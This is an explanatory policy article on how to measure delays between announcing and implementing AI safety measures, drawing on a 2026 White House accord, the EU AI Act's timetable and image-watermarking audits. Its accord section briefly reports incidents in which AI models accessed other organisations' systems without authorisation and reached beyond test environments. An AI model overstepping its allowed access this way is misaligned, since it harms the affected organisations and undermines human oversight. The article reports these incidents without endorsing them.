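# Measuring the lag between announced and implemented AI safety measures

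## What is the lag between an announced and an implemented AI safety measure?

An AI safety measure is a specific step meant to make artificial intelligence safer, such as a test for dangerous capabilities before a model goes on sale, an outside audit, or a duty to report accidents. Governments and companies usually announce these steps before they take them. The lag is the time between the announcement and a later event that the analyst chooses, such as the day a law begins to bind companies or the day an auditor delivers findings. It ranges from almost zero to years, and for many measures it is still unknown because the work is unfinished.

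The lag is the time between two dates, and nearly all the difficulty in measuring it lies in deciding which dates to use. A pledge that six companies made at the White House in autumn 2026 is a convenient first example because it is short, recent and still in progress.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now wants federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. (Reports from December list Elon Musk's company as SpaceX rather than xAI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording to a series of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI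 and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The text is about a page long, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day, commits to four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them hacking into systems;
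- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of the four had a date. Some administrative steps followed quickly. Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October, and *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that it had formally adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force also told the AI labs to report incidents. The companies still had no deadlines.

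The dated steps came on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, when the task force met the six companies. The table shows the September commitments beside those steps, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists from the White House's statement.

| Commitment of 29 September | Step agreed on 3 December | Deadline | Days after signing | Still without a date |
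|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | 93 | Controls fully in operation |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | 124 | Controls fully in operation |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | 93 | The team's first finding on whether the controls work |
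| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 | 93 | A finished audit |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | 124 | Repair of whatever problems the committee learns of |

A company must hire its auditor by December 31 but has no deadline for completing the audit. It must have minimum standards for its controls by the end of January, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The deadlines apply to steps a company can complete by signing a contract, writing a memo or scheduling a meeting, not to the slower and more uncertain work.

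The wording also loosened slightly between September and December. In September the companies promised an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The sentence Reuters quotes from the December statement, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions only "an external auditor". The companies "committed to" having minimum standards by 31 January, but said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Some coverage missed this difference and reported that the committees must meet. Anyone who builds a dataset of deadlines from news reports will often find such discrepancies, which are a good reason to check the original wording.

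The December meeting still mattered. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that it "adds heft to the agreement", which seems right because companies had no deadlines to miss before 3 December.

### The basic terms, applied to the accord

The accord contains several measures, so it has no single lag. "Hire an external auditor" and "have minimum internal standards in place" are separate measures, and a company can complete them months apart or complete only one. With six companies and five dated steps, there are thirty cases to follow.

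The announcement is the first dated public statement that someone will take the measure. For the auditor, that is 29 September, when Trump published the signed text. That text did not promise a roadmap, so the roadmap's announcement date is 3 December, and the measure itself consists of making another announcement. The choice of starting date can change the lag considerably. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December has taken 93 days counting from the signing, but only 28 counting from the 3 December meeting that set the deadline.

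Milestones are the dated events between the announcement and any effect. The accord has already passed a few, including the task force's charter and the agreement on deadlines. The analyst has to choose which milestone counts as "implementation" and state that choice, and people closer to the accord chose differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the signing as the completion of the task, with the companies now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord too but called it only "a start". The lag was therefore zero days on Sacks's reading and had only just begun on Amodei's.

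Lag and slippage are easy to confuse:

lag = date of the milestone − date of the announcement

slippage = date of the milestone − deadline for that milestone

Suppose a company signs a contract with an auditor on 20 January 2027. Its lag to hiring is 113 days, counted from the announcement, and its slippage is 20 days, counted from the deadline it had set. If the auditor delivers a first assessment on 30 June, the lag to a finished audit is 274 days, but the slippage is undefined because nobody set a deadline for the assessment. Slippage alone is a poor guide to how quickly a promise turns into practice, because it can't be measured for promises without deadlines.

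On 6 December 2026, all five deadlines were still ahead. Statisticians would call a company that had not yet hired its auditor by that day a censored case, meaning one that is still unfinished. The correct entry for its lag is "more than 68 days". It would be a mistake to leave the company out, or to enter 93 days on the assumption that it will meet its deadline.

Compliance means doing what the text of a measure requires, while effect means a change in conduct or risk that the measure caused. A company that hires a weak auditor on 30 December complies, but the measure has no effect if the auditor finds nothing and the company's models keep accessing other people's computers.

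Auditors have been the most worried about this version of events so far. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the accord when discussing who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules for the profession so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people who sell audits and would gain from stricter rules. The accord's text still supports their concern, since "hire an external auditor" sets no standard for the auditor.

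The opposite problem also makes it hard to measure the accord's effect. If a company already had a safety team in September, it complies on the first day without having changed anything in response to the accord.

### Three kinds of measure, and who can enforce them

AI safety measures reach the public as laws, company safety frameworks or pledges. The practical difference is who can act when a measure isn't implemented.

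Regulators, prosecutors and courts can enforce a law, and sometimes private citizens can too. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-fraud statute and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. Their case doesn't depend on any promise OpenAI made.

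A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models and responding to dangerous capabilities. The company writes, interprets and can rewrite the framework, so its managers and board are normally responsible for enforcing it. Outsiders can enforce it only where a law provides a way to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

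A pledge is a voluntary promise to a government or at a summit, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The accord is a pledge, and it follows several earlier rounds of them. Trump called it "morally binding". Safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. When reporters asked, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection regulator. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that five days after the signing, Trump chose the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence to lead the new task force. That gives the companies someone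 to answer to, but it doesn't by itself create a penalty.

The threat of a law can back up a pledge. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But this threat may put little pressure on them, because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress, in Duball's account, is at an impasse.

Measures also move between the three forms. The News International notes that internal controls and outside audits appear in state and federal draft rules as well as in the accord. A tracker should therefore record the form along with the measure, because an outside audit promised in a pledge and one required by statute have different announcements, deadlines and people waiting for the result.

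### Inside and outside lags

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI. In 1948 Milton Friedman, writing about government attempts to smooth out booms and slumps, divided the delay into three parts: from the need for action to someone recognising it, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Economists now usually call the first two together the inside lag, because they occur inside the institutions that make policy, and the third the outside lag. Friedman worried that long delays can make a sensible policy harmful, since a stimulus meant for a slump may arrive during the next boom.

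The accord fits the scheme reasonably well. Recognition came late. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents. The accord was signed 54 days later, on 29 September, which is quick for an accord involving a president and six large companies. The outside lag began that day, and its length is unknown. It will last at least until some company's controls prevent an incident.

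The analogy with monetary policy is imperfect in two ways. When a central bank decides to change its interest rate, the change takes effect practically at once. With AI measures, one party often decides and another has to do the work, so a long period of hiring, drafting and building comes between the decision and anything that could have an effect. Most of the dates in this subject fall in that period. Economists can also watch inflation and employment to see when a policy begins to work, but nobody publishes a monthly figure for how safe AI models are.

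The starting point also differs, because the lag as defined here runs from the announcement, which doesn't always fall at the same point in Friedman's sequence. A company that signs a pledge announces and decides on the same day, so everything measured afterwards is outside lag. A government that proposes a bill has announced a measure but not adopted it, so part of the inside lag is still to come. A raw comparison ("pledges take three months, laws take three years") would therefore be unfair to laws. A pledge skips legislative approval, but it also lacks the enforcement power that approval provides.

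### Why the number matters

The lag matters to legislators because they must now decide whether to leave safety to the accord or write a statute. If pledges of this kind usually become working controls within a few months, legislators lose little by waiting. But if pledges usually stall after the auditors are hired, waiting does a lot of harm, and legislators should already have started on a bill, since it would take years to bind anyone. Delay can also make a bill outdated. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that the principles in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress, according to Duball. Friedman's late stimulus has a similar problem, though here the inside lag alone was enough to do the damage.

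Companies care about the lag partly because acting early is expensive. A company that builds real controls in October pays engineers to do the work and releases products more slowly, while a rival that waits for the deadline does neither. Without dates, outsiders can't tell the two apart. Investors have an interest too. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and shareholders might reasonably ask how long that usually takes.

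During the lag, everyone else remains exposed to the risks the measure is meant to reduce. The six companies kept running their models after 29 September without waiting for the auditors, and a person who read that day that AI firms had agreed to outside audits could easily have thought the audits were already under way. The models also change during the lag. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an auditor hired in December may report on a model that the company has since replaced.

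A short lag is not good in itself. Minimum standards that a company writes in eight weeks to meet a January deadline may be worse than standards it spends six months writing. The quickest way for a company to shorten its measured lag is also to promise something easier.

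## Which event should count as implementation?

David Sacks and Dario Amodei disagreed about how far the White House accord had progressed because they had different events in mind. Many arguments about whether a safety measure is "in place" have the same cause. They are easier to resolve when someone first lists and dates the possible events in order, then decides which one to call implementation.

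### Milestones for laws, frameworks and pledges

Laws leave the longest trail of dates:

1. Proposal: a government or legislator publishes a bill.
2. Adoption: the legislature passes the final text.
3. Entry into force: the text becomes law, often without yet obliging anyone to do anything.
4. Date of application: the duties begin to bind the companies they cover.
5. Working enforcer: a regulator has the powers and staff to take on a case.
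6. First enforcement: the regulator opens a case, orders a change or imposes a fine.
7. Changed conduct: companies behave differently because of the law.

A company's safety framework has fewer, and the company controls most of them:

1. Promise: the company says it will write a framework.
2. Publication: anyone can read it.
3. Safeguards in place: the tests, security controls and staff it describes actually exist.
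4. First use in a release decision: managers apply it to a real model and decide whether to release, restrict or hold it back.
5. Outside check: someone the company doesn't control confirms that this happened.

Pledges have the shortest list:

1. Signature.
2. Dated plan: the signatories say what they will do by when.
3. Published evidence: a company describes what it did in enough detail for others to test.
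4. Verified action: an outsider tests it.

The White House accord reached the dated plan on 3 December 2026, and only for some of its steps.

Events usually follow these sequences, but not always. A company may change its product well before a law applies, to avoid redesigning it twice. A law may also start to apply before anyone can enforce it. That nearly happened with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. A dataset therefore needs a separate date for every milestone, because a single "stage reached" column would imply that a measure at step six has already passed steps one to five.

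Even routine early dates, such as adoption, need a definition. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, puts the adoption of that amending regulation on 29 May 2026. The regulation's own title gives the date as 8 July, so two careful analysts could record adoption dates 40 days apart.

### The 17-year figure in medicine

Medical researchers ran into this problem first. Writers on health policy have long repeated that research takes 17 years, on average, to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that the studies behind the figure had measured different intervals.

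Balas and Boren (2000) estimated that original research took 17 years to reach practice, by adding together other people's results for separate stages. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) worked backwards from recent papers on the care of newborns through four generations of citations, so their endpoint was a publication rather than treatment of patients. Three of their five medical advances took 17 years, and the other two took 13 and 21. Wratschko (2009) timed drugs from discovery to sale, and 17 years was the top of the range.

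Balas and Boren reached their total of 17 years by adding up estimates for separate stages. One of the studies they used found a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, and including that range changes the total to between 17 and 23 years. Adding medians can also give the wrong total. In a study of AIDS trials in the same review, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to first journal submission, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. Those medians add up to 4.8 years, but the median from registration to publication was 5.5 years. For the same reason, adding typical times for drafting, adoption and enforcement is not a reliable way to estimate the lag of an AI law.

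Balas and Boren's composite was the only study in the review that ended at implementation. Much of the literature stopped at publication because that is the easiest event to measure. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement on 17 years may partly reflect how far back citation indexes and people's memories go. The assumed lag also affects estimates of what research returns. A British study of heart-disease research assumed a 17-year lag and put the return from health gains at 9% a year. The return would have been 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

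According to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, the idea of a 17-year average gained considerable traction even after the review criticized it in detail.

Wooding and Grant later joined a larger team that tried to develop better milestones. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) narrowed nearly 200 candidates to 11, looking for milestones that had an unambiguous date, had a real bearing on where the delay arises, and were recorded in generally available information. The last of the 11, and the one patients care about most, is the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice. There was still no rule for dating it, only the guidance that it "will vary by intervention".

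### An early milestone or a late one?

The same three tests sort the AI milestones fairly well. A law's date of application passes all of them. Changed conduct matters most but has no clear date and often no public record. The first use of a framework in a release decision falls in between, because the model's release date is public but only the company knows whether the framework influenced the decision.

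Early milestones, such as signature, are useful mainly because officials publish the dates. Analysts in different countries will find the same date, and they can compare fifty laws without interviewing anyone. But early milestones mostly record paperwork. If signature counts as implementation, nearly every pledge has a lag of zero, and a ranking by speed would put voluntary promises ahead of statutes.

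Late milestones, such as changed conduct, come closer to showing whether models have become safer, which is what people want to know. But companies change their conduct gradually and one product at a time, outsiders learn of a change only when somebody looks, and the company may have had other reasons for it. Few AI measures have reached this stage, so if an analyst counts only changed conduct as implementation, almost every case in the dataset will be censored.

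Reporting two named milestones, one early and one late, is better than defending either alone. If there is room for only one number, the choice should depend on the question. A legislator planning a bill needs the date of application, because a drafter can control it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a pledge needs the date of verified action, even if the lag can only be recorded as "more than 800 days".

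### When the clock starts

Hanney and colleagues also found no agreement in the medical literature about when to start measuring the lag. For AI measures, starting at the announcement works in simple cases but leaves some awkward ones unresolved.

Politicians often say a measure is coming before they can describe it. In July 2023 the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) mentioned that the administration was developing an executive order on AI, without saying what the order would require. President Biden signed it on 30 October, 101 days later. The lag for any specific duty in that order should be measured from October, because in July nobody outside the government could have listed the duties, let alone checked them.

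The lag shouldn't be counted from a leaked draft, because the people who would have to act have promised nothing and can still drop the plan. The date of the leak is still worth recording separately, because companies may start preparing as soon as they read the draft, and a lag counted from the official announcement will then understate the time they had.

The lag can be measured from a bill's date only for duties that were already in the bill. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but according to the European Parliament, legislators added the chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. Measuring the lag for those rules from 2021 would include time before they existed.

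Re-announcements are the most common source of error. On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They affirmed a commitment, among others, to help users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. OpenAI had already promised this at the White House in July 2023 and had begun labelling images in February 2024. Measuring from the Seoul summit therefore gives OpenAI a lag of minus 105 days.

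The lag should be measured from the date a company first made a promise, even if the company later repeated it. For Mistral and Samsung, which did not sign the White House pledge, that is the date of the Seoul commitments. If a promise changes, the new version should get its own start date. The White House pledge, for example, differed somewhat depending on when a company signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 signatories, including OpenAI, made promises about models more powerful than the industry's current best, while the companies that joined in September, including IBM, made promises about models more powerful than their own.

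If the starting date is still disputed, analysts can report the interval between two named milestones, such as publication and application, instead of a total lag.

### Labels on AI-generated images, step by step

Few safety measures have passed as many milestones as the labelling of AI-generated images. A company can put a visible label on the image or mark the file in a way that software can recognise. Machine-readable marks include metadata, which is text stored in the file alongside the image, and invisible watermarks, which are small changes to the pixels that a detector can find. Metadata is easy to remove. Many large companies follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard adds a cryptographic signature to the metadata so that others can check that it is authentic.

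The table counts every date from the 2023 White House pledge.

| Milestone | Date | Days since the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Seven companies sign the pledge | 21 July 2023 | 0 |
| Google offers a watermarking tool to some customers | 29 August 2023 | 39 |
| OpenAI adds metadata to its images | 6 February 2024 | 200 |
| EU publishes the AI Act | 12 July 2024 | 357 |
| AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 377 |
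| Researchers publish an audit of 50 image generators | March 2025 | about 600 |
| EU marking duty applies to new systems | 2 August 2026 | 1,108 |
| EU marking duty applies to systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | 1,230 |
| First fine for a system already on the market | not reached by 6 December 2026 | more than 1,234 |

The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023) quoted the White House as saying that the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately". They had promised to develop "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, to let users know when content is AI-generated. A company can begin developing something immediately and never finish, so the wording didn't set a deadline.

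Google moved first. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) announced a test version of a tool that hides a watermark in an image's pixels, available only to a limited number of business customers. Google can hardly have built SynthID in the 39 days between the pledge and the announcement, so the work must have begun earlier, and the short lag is weak evidence that the pledge caused anything.

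OpenAI followed in February 2024, adding C2PA metadata to images from the web version of ChatGPT and from its developer interface. Silicon Republic (2024) reported that mobile users would get the change by 12 February. Meta announced labels for AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads on the same day as OpenAI's announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI will now add labels to AI-generated images following Meta* (2024). Later that year, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) dated the change only to "earlier this year". An analyst who found only that page would not have an exact date to record.

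Building a tool is a poor milestone for implementation by itself. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper on watermarks in AI-written text, notes that OpenAI built a text watermark and then withheld it.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They chose ten from companies that run their own models, thirty from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten from Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other usually asked for a deep fake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They also read each system's documentation, inspected the metadata and ran the watermark detectors they could obtain.

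Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and they describe that share as having "adequate" watermarking. Their results also allow stricter counts. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, and excluding them leaves 14 systems (28%). Six of those 14 relied on plain metadata alone, which the researchers doubt is robust enough for EU law, and excluding those leaves eight (16%). Only four systems (8%) always put a visible label on the deep fake, and another five let users avoid it, for instance by paying. The true share with some machine-readable mark could be higher than 38%, because the researchers may have missed undisclosed watermarks and some metadata may have been lost when a system had no download button.

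These low figures don't show that the White House signatories broke their word. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator all had machine-readable marks. Most of the unmarked systems were smaller apps and models hosted on Hugging Face. But two of the hosted models were Stability AI's, so a mark in a company's own product can be missing when the model runs on someone else's site. It's also hard to credit the pledge for the marks, because Midjourney, Runway, Ideogram and xAI marked their images without signing it.

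Company documents give a much higher figure. Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024, and the signatories averaged 92.2% on the watermarking commitment. Many got full marks because they make no image or audio models. The eight that do averaged 83.9%. Someone could quote either 92% or 38% as the share of companies that had implemented watermarking, depending on whether they used what signatories wrote about themselves or what a sample of the whole market produced.

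An audit is also an awkward milestone because it shows only what was in place at one time. If a generator marked its images in early 2025, its maker had added the marks at some unknown earlier date. If it didn't, its lag was longer than about 20 months. Audit findings also go out of date. The audit found only C2PA marks in ChatGPT's images, but OpenAI now combines C2PA metadata with Google's SynthID watermark and runs a public page for checking images.

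Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) separately covers the visible disclosure of deep fakes. The marking duty applied from 2 August 2026, 751 days after the EU published the Act.

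The European Union gave systems already on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December, which brings the lag from publication to 873 days. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. The slippage for existing systems is 122 days against the original date and zero against the amended one. December is probably the more meaningful date for the public, since most popular image generators were on the market well before August. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, so some images will never carry a mark.

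Detailed guidance came late. The European Commission announced the final voluntary code on 10 June, 53 days before the duty began (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), and adopted its guidelines on Article 50 only on 20 July. About 190 organisations have signed the code, and the Commission plans to focus its enforcement for these signatories on whether they follow it.

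The date of application seems to have changed behaviour in at least one case. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic signed the White House pledge in July 2023 but did not set out how it would mark Claude's text until August 2026, as the duty took effect. This did not breach the pledge, whose detailed terms covered audio and images, but it suggests that a binding date can prompt a company to act where a general promise about AI content had not.

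The later milestones are still open. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but by 6 December the duty had applied to existing systems for only four days. No date has been set for an outside check. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 doesn't require a shared test protocol or an independent audit, and lets companies control the tools that detect their own marks. Every provider could therefore comply without any outsider measuring how well the marks survive.

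### How a database's status labels can mislead

Rather than collect all these dates by hand, many analysts will begin with a database such as AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's public archive of AI laws, policies and pledges. Its entries list each document's status and the dates it was proposed and enacted, fields that suit statutes much better than pledges.

AGORA lists the White House pledge as proposed and enacted on the same day, 21 July 2023. It lists the Seoul commitments as proposed on 21 May 2024 and "not yet enacted", although, according to the text in the same entry, the organisations "have agreed" to them. The Seoul entry comes with caveats, since AGORA collected its copy on 22 September 2024 and a second editor had not yet reviewed the summary.

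Subtracting the recorded dates would give a lag of zero days for the White House pledge and more than 929 days, still growing, for Seoul. Yet the two events were much alike, in that companies agreed to a list of promises and governments announced it. Nine organisations took part in both, so the data would show each of them implementing one pledge immediately and running years overdue on the other.

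Neither number measures whether the companies did what they promised. For a pledge, it is safest to treat "enacted" as "signed", which gives 21 May 2024 for Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments also recorded the signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. That promise can be met late, so it needs a separate row with its deadline and each company's publication date.

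## How long does an AI law take to become a binding duty?

A law starts to bind companies on its date of application, so that date is the natural endpoint for comparing laws. The EU AI Act imposed its first duties three years and nine months after the European Commission first proposed it, and will impose its last more than seven years after that proposal. Laws in South Korea, China and three US states have taken, or will take, between six months and just under three years. But some of the faster laws followed earlier bills that failed, and other bills never became law.

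### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The member states' governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 without yet obliging any company to do anything. The duties start in stages:

- Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, came first.
- Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, followed six months later.
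- Duties for high-risk systems come last. Some of these systems stand alone and help with sensitive decisions, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit (the Act lists them in its Annex III). Others are part of products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I).

The table combines the timeline from the European Parliament with the Act's amended text.

| Milestone | Date | Days since the proposal | Years and months |
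|---|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | 3 years 3 months |
| First eight bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 1,383 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties apply to new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 | 4 years 3 months |
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 5 years 3 months |
| Older general-purpose models must comply | 2 August 2027 | 2,294 | 6 years 3 months |
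| Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2,416 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2,660 | 7 years 3 months |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 | 3,390 | 9 years 3 months |

The EU took 1,198 days to turn its proposal into a law in force, about half of the 2,416-day wait for stand-alone high-risk systems. It then gave companies 731 days to prepare, and later added another 487.

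Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so a fairer starting point for those duties is 14 June 2023, when Parliament voted for them as part of its negotiating position. Counted from that vote, the lag is 780 days, about half as long.

Legislators can also weaken a duty after it begins to apply. From 2 February 2025, companies that made or used AI systems had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support their staff's learning, and they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stronger duty lasted 540 days, and the weaker one should have its own row in a dataset.

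### Why the high-risk dates moved

The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage risks, keep logs and reach a suitable level of accuracy, but it leaves out most of the technical detail. Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies, are meant to supply that detail. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must start by assuming that its system meets the matching legal requirement. Companies may comply in some other way, but then they have to show that their system meets the requirement.

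On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The deadline was April 2025, which would have left companies about 15 months to apply the standards before August 2026. But the Act was still a proposal when the Commission made the request. The EU published the final text 417 days later, so the drafters spent more than a year writing technical rules for a law whose wording could still change.

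In September 2024 the two bodies told the Commission about "significant delays". By April 2025 they were saying publicly that the standards would come in 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless gave them 69 days, until 31 August 2025, to deliver ten items. They had already said these items would not arrive that year, so any delay past this second deadline reveals little about how the work went.

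Even the deadline is easy to get wrong. The standards committee's slides for national officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give it as August 2026, a year later than the deadline in the Commission's decision. An analyst who relied on the slides would record the first standard as early.

The same slides give three reasons for the slow pace: the subject was new and technically difficult, participants from more than 20 countries had to agree, and the publicity had drawn in many experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, in *What happened*, adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. All of this was fairly predictable in 2023, which suggests that the original 23 months were too few.

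On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives called for a two-year delay, or "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The next day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission proposed a postponement 138 days later, on 19 November, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law (Euronews, 2025).

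The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states had not named the bodies that would enforce the Act, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the member states' delays the more important cause. Her position is legally stronger, because a company can comply without a harmonised standard but nobody can supervise it without an authority. In practice, the missing standards probably mattered more to companies, which had to decide what to build.

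#### The first standard arrives

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft in the public consultation, the bodies could skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. As a result, companies may build their compliance systems around a first edition with known problems and later have to rework those systems.

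One standard has made it through. EN 18286 describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records through which an AI provider keeps its products in line with the Act. It has at least four dates that someone could call its arrival:

1. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.
2. They adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.
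3. They announced its publication on 30 July, in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
4. The Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October.

The October date counts legally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether a standard matches the Act, and that only the listing creates the presumption of conformity. The listing came 1,241 days after the request. The July date is a fairer measure of slippage, because the deadline applied to the standards bodies' work and not to the Commission's check. By that date, EN 18286 was 315 days late. The European Parliament's timeline describes the remaining standards as still under development in October 2026, when they were more than 400 days overdue.

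#### The Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 487 days, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the date for high-risk AI in regulated products by 366 days, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delays to standards, guidance and national authorities not being in place on time.

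A footnote in the regulation also settles the disagreement over its adoption date. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, decided on 29 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms Parliament's June vote. The 8 July in the regulation's title is the day the two institutions' presidents signed it. The 29 May in Parliament's timeline matches neither vote and looks like a slip for 29 June. If adoption means that the legislature has passed the final text, 29 June is the right date to record.

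Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started after a transition period once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Legislators instead made the latest possible date the fixed start date. This helps companies plan and makes the lag easy to calculate, but the duties will start on that date even if the standards don't exist.

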